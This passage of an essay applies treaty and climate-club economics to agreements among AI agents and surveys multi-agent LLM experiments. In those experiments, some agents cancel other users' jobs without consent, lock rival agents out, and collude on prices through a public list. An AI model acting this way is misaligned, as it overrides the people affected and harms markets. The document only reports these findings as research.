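*Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* (Dutta and Mateen, 2025) calculates how well transfers work as the number of countries grows. Its model has the same costs and benefits as the FAO's pollution treaty, in which at most three countries sign. If members can pay outsiders to clean up more, about half of all countries can join. Total clean-up then reaches 55% of the efficient level with ten countries and 50% with a thousand, compared with 16% and 0.1% without transfers.

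The payers' incentive comes from a threshold number of members, below which they offer no transfers. By the paper's formulas, with ten countries and the FAO's numbers, five members would each pay 5,000 and end up with 12,000. If one left and the payments stopped, it would get only 8,600. But the remaining four would each get 10,400 if they kept paying and 5,600 if they stopped, so they would have to commit in advance to stopping, which is another form of the commitment that Carraro and Siniscalco required.

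Dutta and Mateen also consider letting every country pay every other, whether or not they are members. Full participation with efficient clean-up is then an equilibrium. If all countries announce their payments at the same time, there can also be inefficient equilibria, because two countries that would both benefit from a third's clean-up may each leave the payment to the other. Announcing payments one after another removes the inefficient equilibria. With a thousand parties, this would require a long sequence of announcements, though software agents could make them quickly.

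### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty on outsiders doesn't require members to hand over money, but how large it must be depends on how much members have to do under the agreement. A library agent never runs more than one test a round, so the temptation to leave is fixed. In the pollution treaty, each member of a larger agreement has to clean up more, so a country that leaves full cooperation saves more.

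| Number of parties | Library: penalty needed to stop one party leaving | As a share of a member's payoff | Pollution treaty: penalty needed | As a share of a member's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 35% | 12,600 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 2.4% | 1.92 million | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.23% | 199 million | 99.6% |

Diluting the library's benefits raises the necessary penalty only slightly, to 0.97 with a hundred agents and never above 1. A fixed penalty can therefore keep a very large agreement stable if the obligations stay fixed, but not if they grow with the number of members.

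The agreement also needs a way to penalize outsiders. Members could, for example, stop dealing with them. Suppose each agent earns 0.01 units a round from dealing with each of the others, and members have to test no matter how few of them there are. The table shows how many other agents must already be members before an agent prefers to join.

| Effect of the penalty on members | Other members needed, out of 99 | Other members needed, out of 999 |
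|---|---|---|
| They lose as much as the outsider | 85 | 535 |
| They lose nothing | 70 | 70 |
| They gain as much as the outsider loses | 0 | 0 |

A boycott of outsiders that hurts both sides can hold a nearly complete agreement together, but it cannot start one, because the first members would cut themselves off from almost everybody. Larger groups have an advantage because each agent has more partners to lose. If an agent's dealings were worth a fixed total, spread over more partners as the group grew, such a boycott would need about 85% of the other agents to take part, whatever the group's size.

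Members may quietly break even a nearly complete boycott. A member that keeps dealing with an outsider earns an extra 0.01 and hardly weakens the penalty, so enforcement is itself a public good on which members can free ride. Carraro and Siniscalco note that when countries differ, some may lose by carrying out sanctions even though they gain from the agreement. Members have no reason to shirk if they gain by imposing the penalty.

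### Nordhaus's climate club

Trade penalties can benefit the countries that impose them, unlike a threat to stop cutting emissions. Nordhaus (2015) proposed in *Climate Clubs* that countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the agreement. A large importer can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business.

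Nordhaus estimated the incentives for the United States when all other high-income countries have joined at a carbon price of $25 a ton. Joining would cost the country $8.2 billion a year without a tariff, but with a 4% tariff it would gain $44.1 billion. About 70% of this change comes from tariffs that the United States would impose on others, and the rest from tariffs it would avoid. The gain from imposing tariffs disappears as membership becomes complete, because no outsiders are left to tax, but the last outsider still faces tariffs from everyone else.

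The full model divides the world into 15 regions and tests 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. It searches for coalitions that no group of regions would want to change by joining or leaving together.

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with changing membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
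| $100 | 9% | About 4, with changing membership |

With a target carbon price of $100, even a 10% tariff doesn't get every region to join. At moderate tariffs, so many regions prefer to pay the tariff that the world's average carbon price is lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one. Nordhaus explains that a country bearing a tenth of the world's climate damage would have to raise its own price from $2.50 to $25 under a $25 target, and from $10 to $100 under a $100 target. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply over that range, while the tariff costs an outsider the same under either target.

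These results assume that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus would change international trade law to forbid retaliation, but Dutta and Mateen point out that discriminatory tariffs violate existing trade rules, and that Europe's planned carbon charges on imports have already drawn threats. Outsiders would probably find it easier to retaliate against a small club than against one containing most of their customers.

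Fifteen regions are also too few to show what would happen among thousands of parties. A small importer has almost no influence on world prices, so its own buyers would bear most of the cost of a tariff. A thousand small parties could impose a profitable tariff only by acting as a bloc, and each would be tempted to drop the tariff to get cheaper goods.

Nordhaus leaves transfers between members out of his climate club because transfers would give members a new reason to break it up. Some members could always gain by agreeing on a new split that favoured them, as happens when a group divides a sum by majority vote. A single carbon price gives members less to divide.

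### Making it costly to leave

A penalty can also apply only to parties that join and then leave. In the four-country example by Grabisch and colleagues, this exit cost may be a payment or damage to a country's reputation. The country that pollution does not harm would gain 1.424 by leaving the full agreement, so an exit cost of that size keeps it in. A cost of 0.889 would keep it in an agreement with two of the other three countries.

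An exit cost by itself can keep a party in an agreement that hurts it. The unharmed country gets a payoff of 4.5 outside the full agreement but only 3.076 inside it. But full cooperation raises the four countries' total payoff from 23.7 to 27.8. Grabisch and colleagues propose a division that gives the unharmed country 4.5 and leaves the other three better off than without an agreement. A country that expected such a division would have less reason to fear being unable to leave.

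Exit costs don't encourage outsiders to join. In the library, an agent that had not yet signed would still get 0.7 more by staying out. If it was unsure how burdensome testing would be, an exit cost would give it another reason not to sign. Exit costs are therefore most useful together with a term that brings parties in, such as a participation threshold.

A one-time exit cost must also be much larger than a per-round penalty. An agent that leaves the library agreement for good gains 0.7 in each later round, which is worth 70 units in total at a discount factor of 0.99. This total does not depend on the number of agents, but it is 70 times what an agent spends on a test.

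### Contract length as an incentive

The length of an agreement can discourage free riding if members need to invest. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012) studies countries that both pollute and invest in clean technology. If an agreement covers emissions but not investment, then when it expires, the other countries can ask one that has invested heavily for deeper cuts, since cutting now costs it less. Countries expect this *hold-up problem*, so they invest too little in short agreements.

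A long agreement postpones the problem, but countries may prefer a short one while an important party is missing, and wait for that party to return. The short agreement leads to less investment, which hurts the absent party too. Because a country's participation can determine how long the agreement lasts, the agreement can attract many members. If the agreement also covered investment, its length would matter little and most countries would free ride, so leaving investment out can make the agreement more stable.

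A version of the library example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose agents with a long contract build better testing tools, which cost each of them 0.1 units a round and raise the value of each test from 0.3 to 0.4. If one of a hundred agents stays out and the others sign for only one round, nobody builds the tools. The outsider gets 29.7 units in that round, but would get 38.9 a round as a member of a long agreement.

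The other 99 would each lose 9.8 units by waiting for a round and then gain 0.4 a round from the returning agent's tests, so they would need 25 rounds to recover the loss. A group of ten would need only two rounds, and a group of a thousand would need 250. A larger group is therefore less likely to wait for one missing member, and also less likely to disband over one.

The threat also depends on investment taking time. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) add a second clean technology that countries can install quickly, and find no underinvestment in it. If that technology is cheap enough, the hold-up problem becomes irrelevant and large agreements are no longer possible. Similarly, a short contract would hardly threaten AI agents that can write their own testing tools in an hour. Contract length might matter more for investments by their principals, such as data centres.

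### Asking for less

Finus and Maus argue in *Modesty May Pay!* (2008) that a treaty can achieve more by requiring less of each member, because more countries will join. Harstad (2019), in *Participation and Free Riding*, describes a trade-off among how many countries an agreement includes, how much it requires and how long it lasts.

In the FAO's pollution treaty, all ten countries can form a stable agreement if the treaty asks members for only 35% of the clean-up that is jointly best for them. Each country then has to do 3.5 times as much as it would alone, instead of ten times as much, and by joining, it still gets the others to do more.

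| Number of countries | Full target: stable members | Share of possible gain | Reduced target | Stable members | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 12% | 35% | 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.12% | 3.7% | 100 | 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.0012% | 0.37% | 1,000 | 0.5% |

The reduced target is far better at every group size, but however many countries there are, none will do more than about 3.7 times the clean-up it would do alone, while the efficient amount keeps growing with the number of countries. The target also has to fall when a country leaves. If the others kept doing the same amount, the leaver would lose only the benefit of its own extra clean-up, which is less than the cost it would save.

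Requiring less of some members than of others can also enlarge an agreement. The large coalitions in Pavlova and de Zeeuw's 2013 study depended on countries that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little damage from it. An agreement that maximises its members' joint payoff requires only small cuts from such a country, because the country would lose a lot by cutting more. The other members also hardly change what they do when it joins, because the damage it suffers adds little to the total they are trying to prevent. The new country therefore gives up little by joining, but the agreement reduces emissions only slightly more than before.

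### Montreal, Kyoto and the size of treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combines several of these terms. It restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund that helps developing countries pay for alternatives. Every member of the United Nations has joined. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable penalty for staying out. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

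Nordhaus simulated Kyoto's design, starting with the industrialised countries that had emission targets and imposing no tariff on outsiders. In every run, members left until no cooperation remained. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions may explain why it did better. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer places to trade the chemicals it controlled, so each new member increased the pressure on the rest to join.

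Montreal and Kyoto also addressed very different problems. Carattini, Fankhauser and colleagues (2021), in *What does Network Analysis teach us about International Environmental Cooperation?*, mention research that attributes Montreal's success to the rapid arrival of a cheap substitute for the most important chemicals. Fossil fuels had no such substitute in 1997. Trade penalties that were strong enough for Montreal might therefore have failed for Kyoto, much as Nordhaus's tariffs fail at a carbon price of $100. Montreal's transfers were not entirely reliable, since Finus reported a large backlog of payments in 2004.

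Both protocols are among the ten largest of the 546 environmental treaties that Carattini and colleagues studied, which were signed between 1948 and 2015. Over that period, the average number of countries per treaty rose from 4 to 31. Some treaties now have more than 75 members, but the number of treaties with fewer than ten has also grown considerably. The average probably rose partly because many countries became independent after 1948.

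These figures count signatures and don't measure how signing changed what countries did. Kyoto is one of the largest treaties, yet by Harstad's figures only 37 countries had emission limits, with cuts of about 5% over five years. The others could join without giving up much. Nordhaus cites a review in which Barrett found that very few treaties led countries to invest much more in global public goods than they otherwise would have. Those that did used penalties in other areas, such as trade restrictions.

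The library could have the same problem. Suppose 60 of the hundred agents already run, for their own benefit, a small automatic check that costs 0.2 units and saves each agent 0.3. If the agreement accepted these checks as a sufficient contribution, it could grow from 4 members to 64 without any extra testing. Judging an agreement therefore requires comparing how much its members test with how much they would have tested without it.

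### Deposits and access conditions for AI agents

A platform where AI agents meet could impose some of these terms more easily than a group of countries could. It could take a deposit from each agent that signs and keep the money if the agent leaves. The deposit would have to be about 70 units to stop an agent from leaving for good if the agent valued the next round at 99% of the current one. A smaller penalty would deter an agent that stayed from occasionally skipping a test. If the platform checked 10% of agents each round, it could take 7 units for each skipped test it found.

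Neither amount rises with the number of agents, but a deposit of 70 units could exclude agents with small budgets. The platform would also have to decide who receives forfeited deposits. Paying them to the other members would make those members willing to report violations, much as tariff revenue makes countries willing to penalise outsiders, but it would also give them a reason to make false accusations.

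Since an agent can avoid a deposit by never signing, the platform might also need to restrict access. It could open its marketplace or job queue only to agents that have signed the testing agreement, though it cannot keep outsiders from using a public library. Nordhaus lists being able to exclude outsiders easily as one of the conditions for a successful club, and a platform can check an agent's membership with almost no effort. An excluded agent also loses access every round, so access has to be worth only 0.7 units a round to keep an agent in the agreement.

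Privileges may work less well if they lose value as more members join. Carraro and Siniscalco describe agreements that reward members with shared technology, which gives them a competitive advantage. The advantage shrinks as more countries join, so existing members may prefer to keep out some countries that want to cooperate. Priority in a job queue could have the same effect, since each new member would slow down the others. Access to a marketplace is safer, because new members bring more business. The platform could also avoid the problem by admitting every agent that accepts the terms, without asking the existing members.

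The strength of an access condition depends on the agent's alternatives. If a marketplace is worth 2 units a round to an agent and a rival without a testing requirement is worth 1.5, the agent loses only 0.5 a round if it is excluded, and it will move to the rival. The first platform would also lose the agent's fees, so it might drop the requirement to keep its customers. Competing platforms could prevent this by agreeing to impose the same requirement, but each would then have a reason to break that agreement.

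## What experiments with growing groups of AI agents found

Most of the predictions so far come from theories about parties that act according to their payoffs. Researchers have begun to test language-model agents in similar situations, but the experiments with the most agents concern coordination, where nobody gains by deviating. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, described one such experiment for the news site ScienceAlert, in which agents chose between two meaningless options and so had no reason to prefer either.

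### Following the majority

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) randomly gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary opinions. They then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it the current opinions of all the others and asked it to choose again. Each agent had about ten turns on average, remembered nothing from earlier turns and received no reward for agreeing. In groups of 50, agents built on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while those built on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

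A single number, β, describes how strongly a model follows the majority. Let m be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. An agent then chooses the first opinion with probability

½ × (1 + tanh(βm)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the *majority force*. If β is 0, the agent in effect flips a coin. If β is 2 and the group is split 60–40, it joins the majority 69% of the time. The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet align, and it fits every model they tested except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

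No lasting majority forms if β is below 1. For all N agents to agree, β must exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of N, because agents occasionally stray even from a unanimous group. With β at 2, about 2% of the agents hold the minority opinion at any time. That is about one agent in a group of 50, so the group will often be unanimous by chance. In a group of 1,000, it is about 20 agents.

For most models, β also falls as the group grows. At some *critical group size*, it drops below the level needed for full agreement, and beyond that size the time to reach agreement grows exponentially with the number of agents.

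| Model | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest group tested |

De Marzo and colleagues split a group of 150 Llama agents along the lines of their disagreement, and kept splitting the resulting groups until they were small enough to agree. One group of 25 agreed quickly. Across models, the critical size, above which groups fail to agree, rises steeply with scores on a general knowledge test. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones can probably agree in much larger groups.

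The critical size for full agreement matters more when an agreement needs every party. A naming rule that 980 of 1,000 agents follow would still prevent most clashes, but an agreement that needs all 1,000 signatures would fail with 980.

The agents in the experiment also had no incentive to break an agreement. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

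*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that following the majority can make an agreement worse by leading agents to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values. Anthropic found a related problem in groups of four agents that each held some of the facts needed for a decision. The facts they had in common pointed to the wrong option, while facts known to individual agents pointed to the right one. Groups built on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups built on other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

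### Why large populations settle on the same word

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, rewarded agents for agreeing. In their *naming game*, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), each agent gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they do not, and it remembers its last five encounters. Once everyone uses the same word, an agent that switches scores 150 points less in its next encounter than if it had not switched, whatever the population size.

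Running thousands of language models for so many rounds would be expensive, so Flint and colleagues extracted the probability that a model would choose each word after every possible memory. With two words and five encounters, there are only 1,365 possible memories. They then simulated large populations of agents that chose words according to these probabilities. The simulations closely matched direct runs of the models.

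The experiments tested eleven pairs of words with populations built on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or Qwen QwQ-32B. Small populations could settle on either word. As the population grew, one word won more often, and above a certain size it won every time the population reached agreement. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", for example, "African" won 63% of the time in the smallest population shown, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew.

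The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". A model's strong lean towards one word can decide the outcome in a tiny group, but a very slight lean matters only when the group is large enough for chance variation in early choices to average out. If 24 agents choose at random, the share that picks a given word typically differs from 50% by about ten percentage points. With 10,000 agents, it differs by only half a point.

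Testing one agent does not reliably reveal this lean, because much of it comes from how the model reacts to past encounters. A Llama agent with no history prefers "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more usually settle on "gay". For the pair "her" and "his", individual agents from all four models have nearly the same tendencies, yet Qwen and Phi populations settle on "her", while populations of the other two models settle on "his".

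For some pairs of words, the losing word would also be stable if everyone already used it. A large population that starts with no history never settles on it. Its members might need an explicit agreement to adopt that word, but none would then have a reason to break the agreement.

Size did not always lead to agreement, however. Large Llama populations often failed to settle between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

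*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), the study that Flint and colleagues extended, also discusses how a committed minority can overturn a convention by refusing to follow it. In theoretical models, the necessary share is 10% to 40% of the population, though some studies of human societies suggest that 0.3% can be enough. In a population of 1,000, that range runs from three agents to 400. A single principal with enough copies of one agent might therefore be able to overturn a convention.

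### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

Agents that draw on a limited resource have more to disagree about. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can message each other. They ran 77 scenarios in four environments. The models were Qwen3.8-max, GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, though not every environment used all five.

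In the first environment, researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies use to bill for their models. In the second, four programmers want their changes merged into a shared codebase before a deadline. In the third, a fully booked clinic receives urgent patients. In the fourth, personal assistants arrange a shared meal or trip.

The table gives results for the two Claude models in the first three environments.

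| Environment | Agents per team | Outcome measured | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 4–16 | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 4 | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 17–52 | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

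In the fourth environment, with 4, 8 or 16 users, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

One of the token-budget scenarios shows how a team can fail when its members do nothing. Four users have jobs that together need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million, and all the jobs start automatically. If no agent steps in, the budget runs out when the average job is about a third finished. All four users would be better off if someone cancelled some jobs, but most would rather the cancelled jobs were someone else's. One user has said that her job, the largest, can wait until Friday.

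Agents in larger teams were less likely to be active, meaning that they tried to change a job at least once. The table shows how many were active, with the numbers calculated from the reported shares.

| Model | Team of 4: share that ever act | Active agents | Team of 16: share that ever act | Active agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 2.6 | 10% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82% | 3.3 | 25% | 4.0 |

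The larger teams had four times as many members but at most slightly more active ones. This resembles the library agreement, where four agents run tests no matter how many agents depend on them. In 96% of runs with sixteen GPT-5.6-terra agents, no agent tried to change anything during the last third of the night.

The resemblance may be partly accidental. The larger teams faced different scenarios, with different jobs and budgets, so these figures do not isolate the effect of size. Teams with lower participation tended to score lower, as did teams that started late or spent tokens on jobs that never finished. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. An agent could fail to do this without intending to free ride.

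Adding a lead agent to the Claude teams improved results at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, the lead's team beat the coordinator with four or eight users, but not in the largest teams. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. The users had told their agents to follow the lead's decisions, so the experiment does not show that agents would accept a leader on their own.

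GPT and Qwen agents imposed an order by cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without the owners' consent, 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. As with a majority vote on the library rewrite, the group could gain while some members lost.

The clinic had the largest teams, and better instructions raised their success rates from below those of their coordinators to well above them. Paliskara and colleagues told each agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to use information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rates rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 teams and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5 teams. A team of several dozen agents therefore does not necessarily do worse than a single agent.

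More communication did not always help either. In the runs compared, Opus 5 teams in the clinic succeeded 81% of the time when their agents could not message each other and 70% of the time when they could. The agents without messaging could still read shared notes about the patients.

In the meal and trip scenarios, runs often failed because an agent hadn't read a message. The agent that placed the order had been sent the user's request in 94% to 99% of runs, but the request was in its context (the text it was working from) in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked orders until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were simply rerun. The check might require much more reading in large groups. If every agent sends one message to each of the others, four agents produce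 12 messages and sixteen produce 240.

### Competing sellers and shared code

In theory, cooperation among sellers should become harder to sustain as their number grows. Suppose n sellers split a market equally at a high price. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole market for one round, after which competition drives everyone's profit to zero. Keeping the high price is worthwhile only if the discount factor, the weight a seller gives next round's profit relative to this round's, is at least 1 − 1/n. This is 0.67 for three sellers, 0.875 for eight and 0.99 for a hundred. The temptation to undercut grows because each seller's share of the market shrinks.

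In Anthropic's pricing experiments with three to eight sellers, the agents colluded even after losing their private channel. They matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic does not report results for each number of sellers, so the experiments do not show whether eight sellers found it harder to collude than three did. A public price list would give a hundred sellers the same information, but each would have more to gain by undercutting the others.

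The conflict over which programming language to use involved three agents in every run. Some of the truces among Mythos agents came only after one agent had locked the others out and then reversed the lockout. It might be harder for one agent to lock out all the others in a larger group, but Anthropic did not test larger groups.

One experiment gave groups of 10 to 80 agents, all with the same aim, 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed code changes made it into the shared version. The decline was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both completed few of them, often because the proposals conflicted.

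Newer models handled this better. Agents built on Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files, so they avoided conflicts but hardly worked together. Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes. The games were poor in every case, so a high merge rate did not mean that the group had done well. The comparison suggests that more capable agents can overcome some of the coordination problems that come with larger groups, but it does not test whether they would resist a temptation to free ride.

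### Contributing to a common pool

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested that temptation in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, each agent chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other and a group without this option. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could put any number into its group's common pool, which grew by 60% before the members divided it equally.

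If all seven join the same group, each token contributed returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to every member, so the contributor loses about 0.77. With a hundred members under the same rule, the contributor would lose about 0.98.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
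| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The o1 and o3-mini models are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They all contributed less than the other models, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily bring more cooperation. But o3-mini contributed more, on average, when it was set to reason harder. At high effort it still earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each agent would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Its agents used punishment more, relative to rewards, than any other model's agents, which may explain part of the loss.

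These models are now old, and newer ones can be generous even when it doesn't benefit them. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in a *collective-risk game*. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, then with probability p all the players lose whatever they have left.

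A fair share of the target is 20 units. If everyone else pays that much, a player that also pays keeps 20. A player that pays nothing causes the group to miss the target, so it expects to keep 40 × (1 − p). Paying is therefore worthwhile only if p is at least 1/2.

Four of the five models paid roughly the fair share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five also paid when there was no risk. Several could correctly identify which strategy would earn more, but this hardly changed what they paid. When the models were told that only their own payoff mattered, most paid less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from low payments at low risk to the fair share at high risk.

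These agents sustain more cooperation than the theory predicts, but this is not evidence that they understand the incentives, because no model consistently chose the most profitable response to partners that followed a fixed script. They might keep contributing to an agreement after it had stopped being useful.

If a group paid exactly its fair shares, one player who stopped paying in the last round could leave the pool two units short and expose everyone to the loss. Groups that had paid more than their fair shares could absorb the shortfall. Without such a reserve, a larger group would have more members whose mistake could ruin the result, as in an agreement that every party must sign.

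Huynh and colleagues also calculated which models would spread if agents tended to copy higher earners. When the whole population was a single group of six, the model that spread was the one that paid least, and groups failed more often. When 30 agents met in random groups of six, a model that paid exactly the fair share came out ahead at moderate and high risk.

For example, suppose p is 0.9 and one agent never pays, while the rest each pay 20. Its group misses the target, so it keeps 4 units on average and its five partners keep 2 each. Within that group, not paying looks like the better strategy. But in a population of 30, an agent that pays its share meets the free rider only 17% of the time and keeps 20 units otherwise, for an average of about 17. Agents that look beyond their own group would therefore copy the payers.

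In this calculation, the population grows while each group stays at six. Larger groups may have the opposite effect. Huynh and colleagues cite a study of a similar game in which language models wrote the strategies. In that study, copying the highest earners drove larger groups towards selfish behaviour that left everyone worse off.

### Choosing coalition partners

Agents may also disagree about whom to work with. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents built on models from the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 families divide into coalitions. With plain prompts, 41.8% of outcomes were Nash-stable, meaning that no agent would gain by switching coalitions. This rose to 58.4% when agents reasoned step by step, and to 73.2% when a structured prompt told them to compare possible coalitions.

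The formula behind these figures makes it doubtful that better prompts help coalitions hold together, even though the figures seem to show this. Each agent has a score between 0 and 1 for each of several skills. A coalition's score for each skill is the highest among its members. The coalition's value is the average of these scores minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3, where k is the number of members. The members divide this value equally.

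Guo and colleagues illustrate the formula with three agents and calculate what a pair and the full group would earn. They do not report what an agent would earn alone, but it can be calculated from the same formula.

| Coalition | Average of best scores | Coordination cost | Value per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

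Alone, agents 2 and 3 would earn 0.30 and 0.34, again far more than in any coalition. The only stable outcome in the example is for all three to work separately.

Different skills would not make a coalition stable either. The average of the best scores cannot exceed the sum of the members' own averages, so before costs, each member's share is at most the strongest member's average score. But the coordination cost per member is 0.15 × k^0.3, which is more than the 0.15 for an agent alone, so the strongest member of any coalition would earn more by leaving. Any coalition of five or more has a negative value, because its total coordination cost exceeds 1, the highest possible score.

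The formula therefore implies that no coalition of two or more agents can be Nash-stable. The reported rates can still be accurate, because Guo and colleagues define a deviation by whether an agent says it would prefer another group. A higher rate could mean that more agents correctly chose to work alone, or that they consistently stayed with groups that were bad for them. Guo and colleagues emphasise that stability depends mainly on consistent preferences, and that an agent which consistently prefers a worse coalition still contributes to a stable outcome.

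Their theory also suggests why consistency may be harder to maintain in larger groups. It gives a minimum probability of stability that shrinks with every close decision the agents face, and larger groups usually face more of these decisions. If agents repeat the same choice 95% of the time, the minimum is at most 60% with ten close decisions and at most 8% with fifty. The actual probability could be much higher, and the study's claims about more than 15 agents are extrapolations.

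### Changing only the number of agents

None of these experiments on conflicting interests changes the number of agents while holding each agent's incentives fixed. De Marzo and colleagues varied group size systematically, as did Flint and colleagues, but both studied situations where no agent gained by breaking with the rest. Paliskara and colleagues changed the scenarios along with the team size. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) kept its public goods game at three players and varied the incentive, so that each unit contributed returned about 0.37, 0.67 or 0.97 units to every player.

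An experiment with AI agents could fill this gap by adapting the design Isaac and colleagues used with groups of 4 to 100 students. Agents would play the library game at the same group sizes, once with a fixed benefit of 0.3 per contribution and once with a benefit of 3/N. If agents contributed less in large groups only in the second version, the cause would probably be the smaller benefit per contribution. If they contributed less in both, the number of agents would matter even when the benefit stayed fixed.

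Cost may explain why experiments with realistic tasks stay small. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios once with Opus 5 teams uses about 3.4 billion tokens, or roughly 46 million per scenario. A simple contribution game would need far fewer tokens, since a hundred agents playing ten rounds produce a thousand short answers.

Flint and colleagues' method could extend such a game to thousands of agents if each decision depended only on a few numbers, such as how many others contributed in the last round. The method would not work for agents that negotiate in words, because there are far too many possible conversations to extract a response to each one.

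## Contracts, bargaining clubs and nested groups for large AI populations

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, imagines that everyone will have a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. A delivery truck's agent could pay the residents of a street for its fumes, or take another route if that were cheaper. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and quote one price for accepting the increase. No experiment with AI agents has come close to the scale Krier imagines.

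Krier argues that governments settle such conflicts mainly because bargaining has been too expensive. Agents could make bargaining very cheap, but many obstacles to agreement in large groups have little to do with its cost.

One of them depends on who starts with the right. Krier notes that starting rights affect who ends up richer and what people can afford to bid, but adds that "the machinery runs either way". With many parties, starting rights also change what can go wrong. Suppose clean air is worth 0.3 units to each of the 10,000 residents, and the factory would accept 1,000 units to cancel its plans. If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents have to pay it to cancel. Any 3,334 of them could split the cost and barely break even, so every resident would rather leave it to the others, however fast the coalition can form. If the residents have the right to clean air, the factory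 pays and nobody can free ride, but each resident can hold out for more money.

### A single price for 10,000 homeowners

Krier proposes a voluntary *bargaining club* to deal with holdouts. When a developer wants to put up an ugly building, each homeowner in the club privately tells its software the lowest payment they would accept. The software turns these minimums into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the developer accepts, every member gets the same amount. Krier argues that members have no reason to exaggerate, because a higher claim would not raise their payment and might lead the developer to reject the offer.

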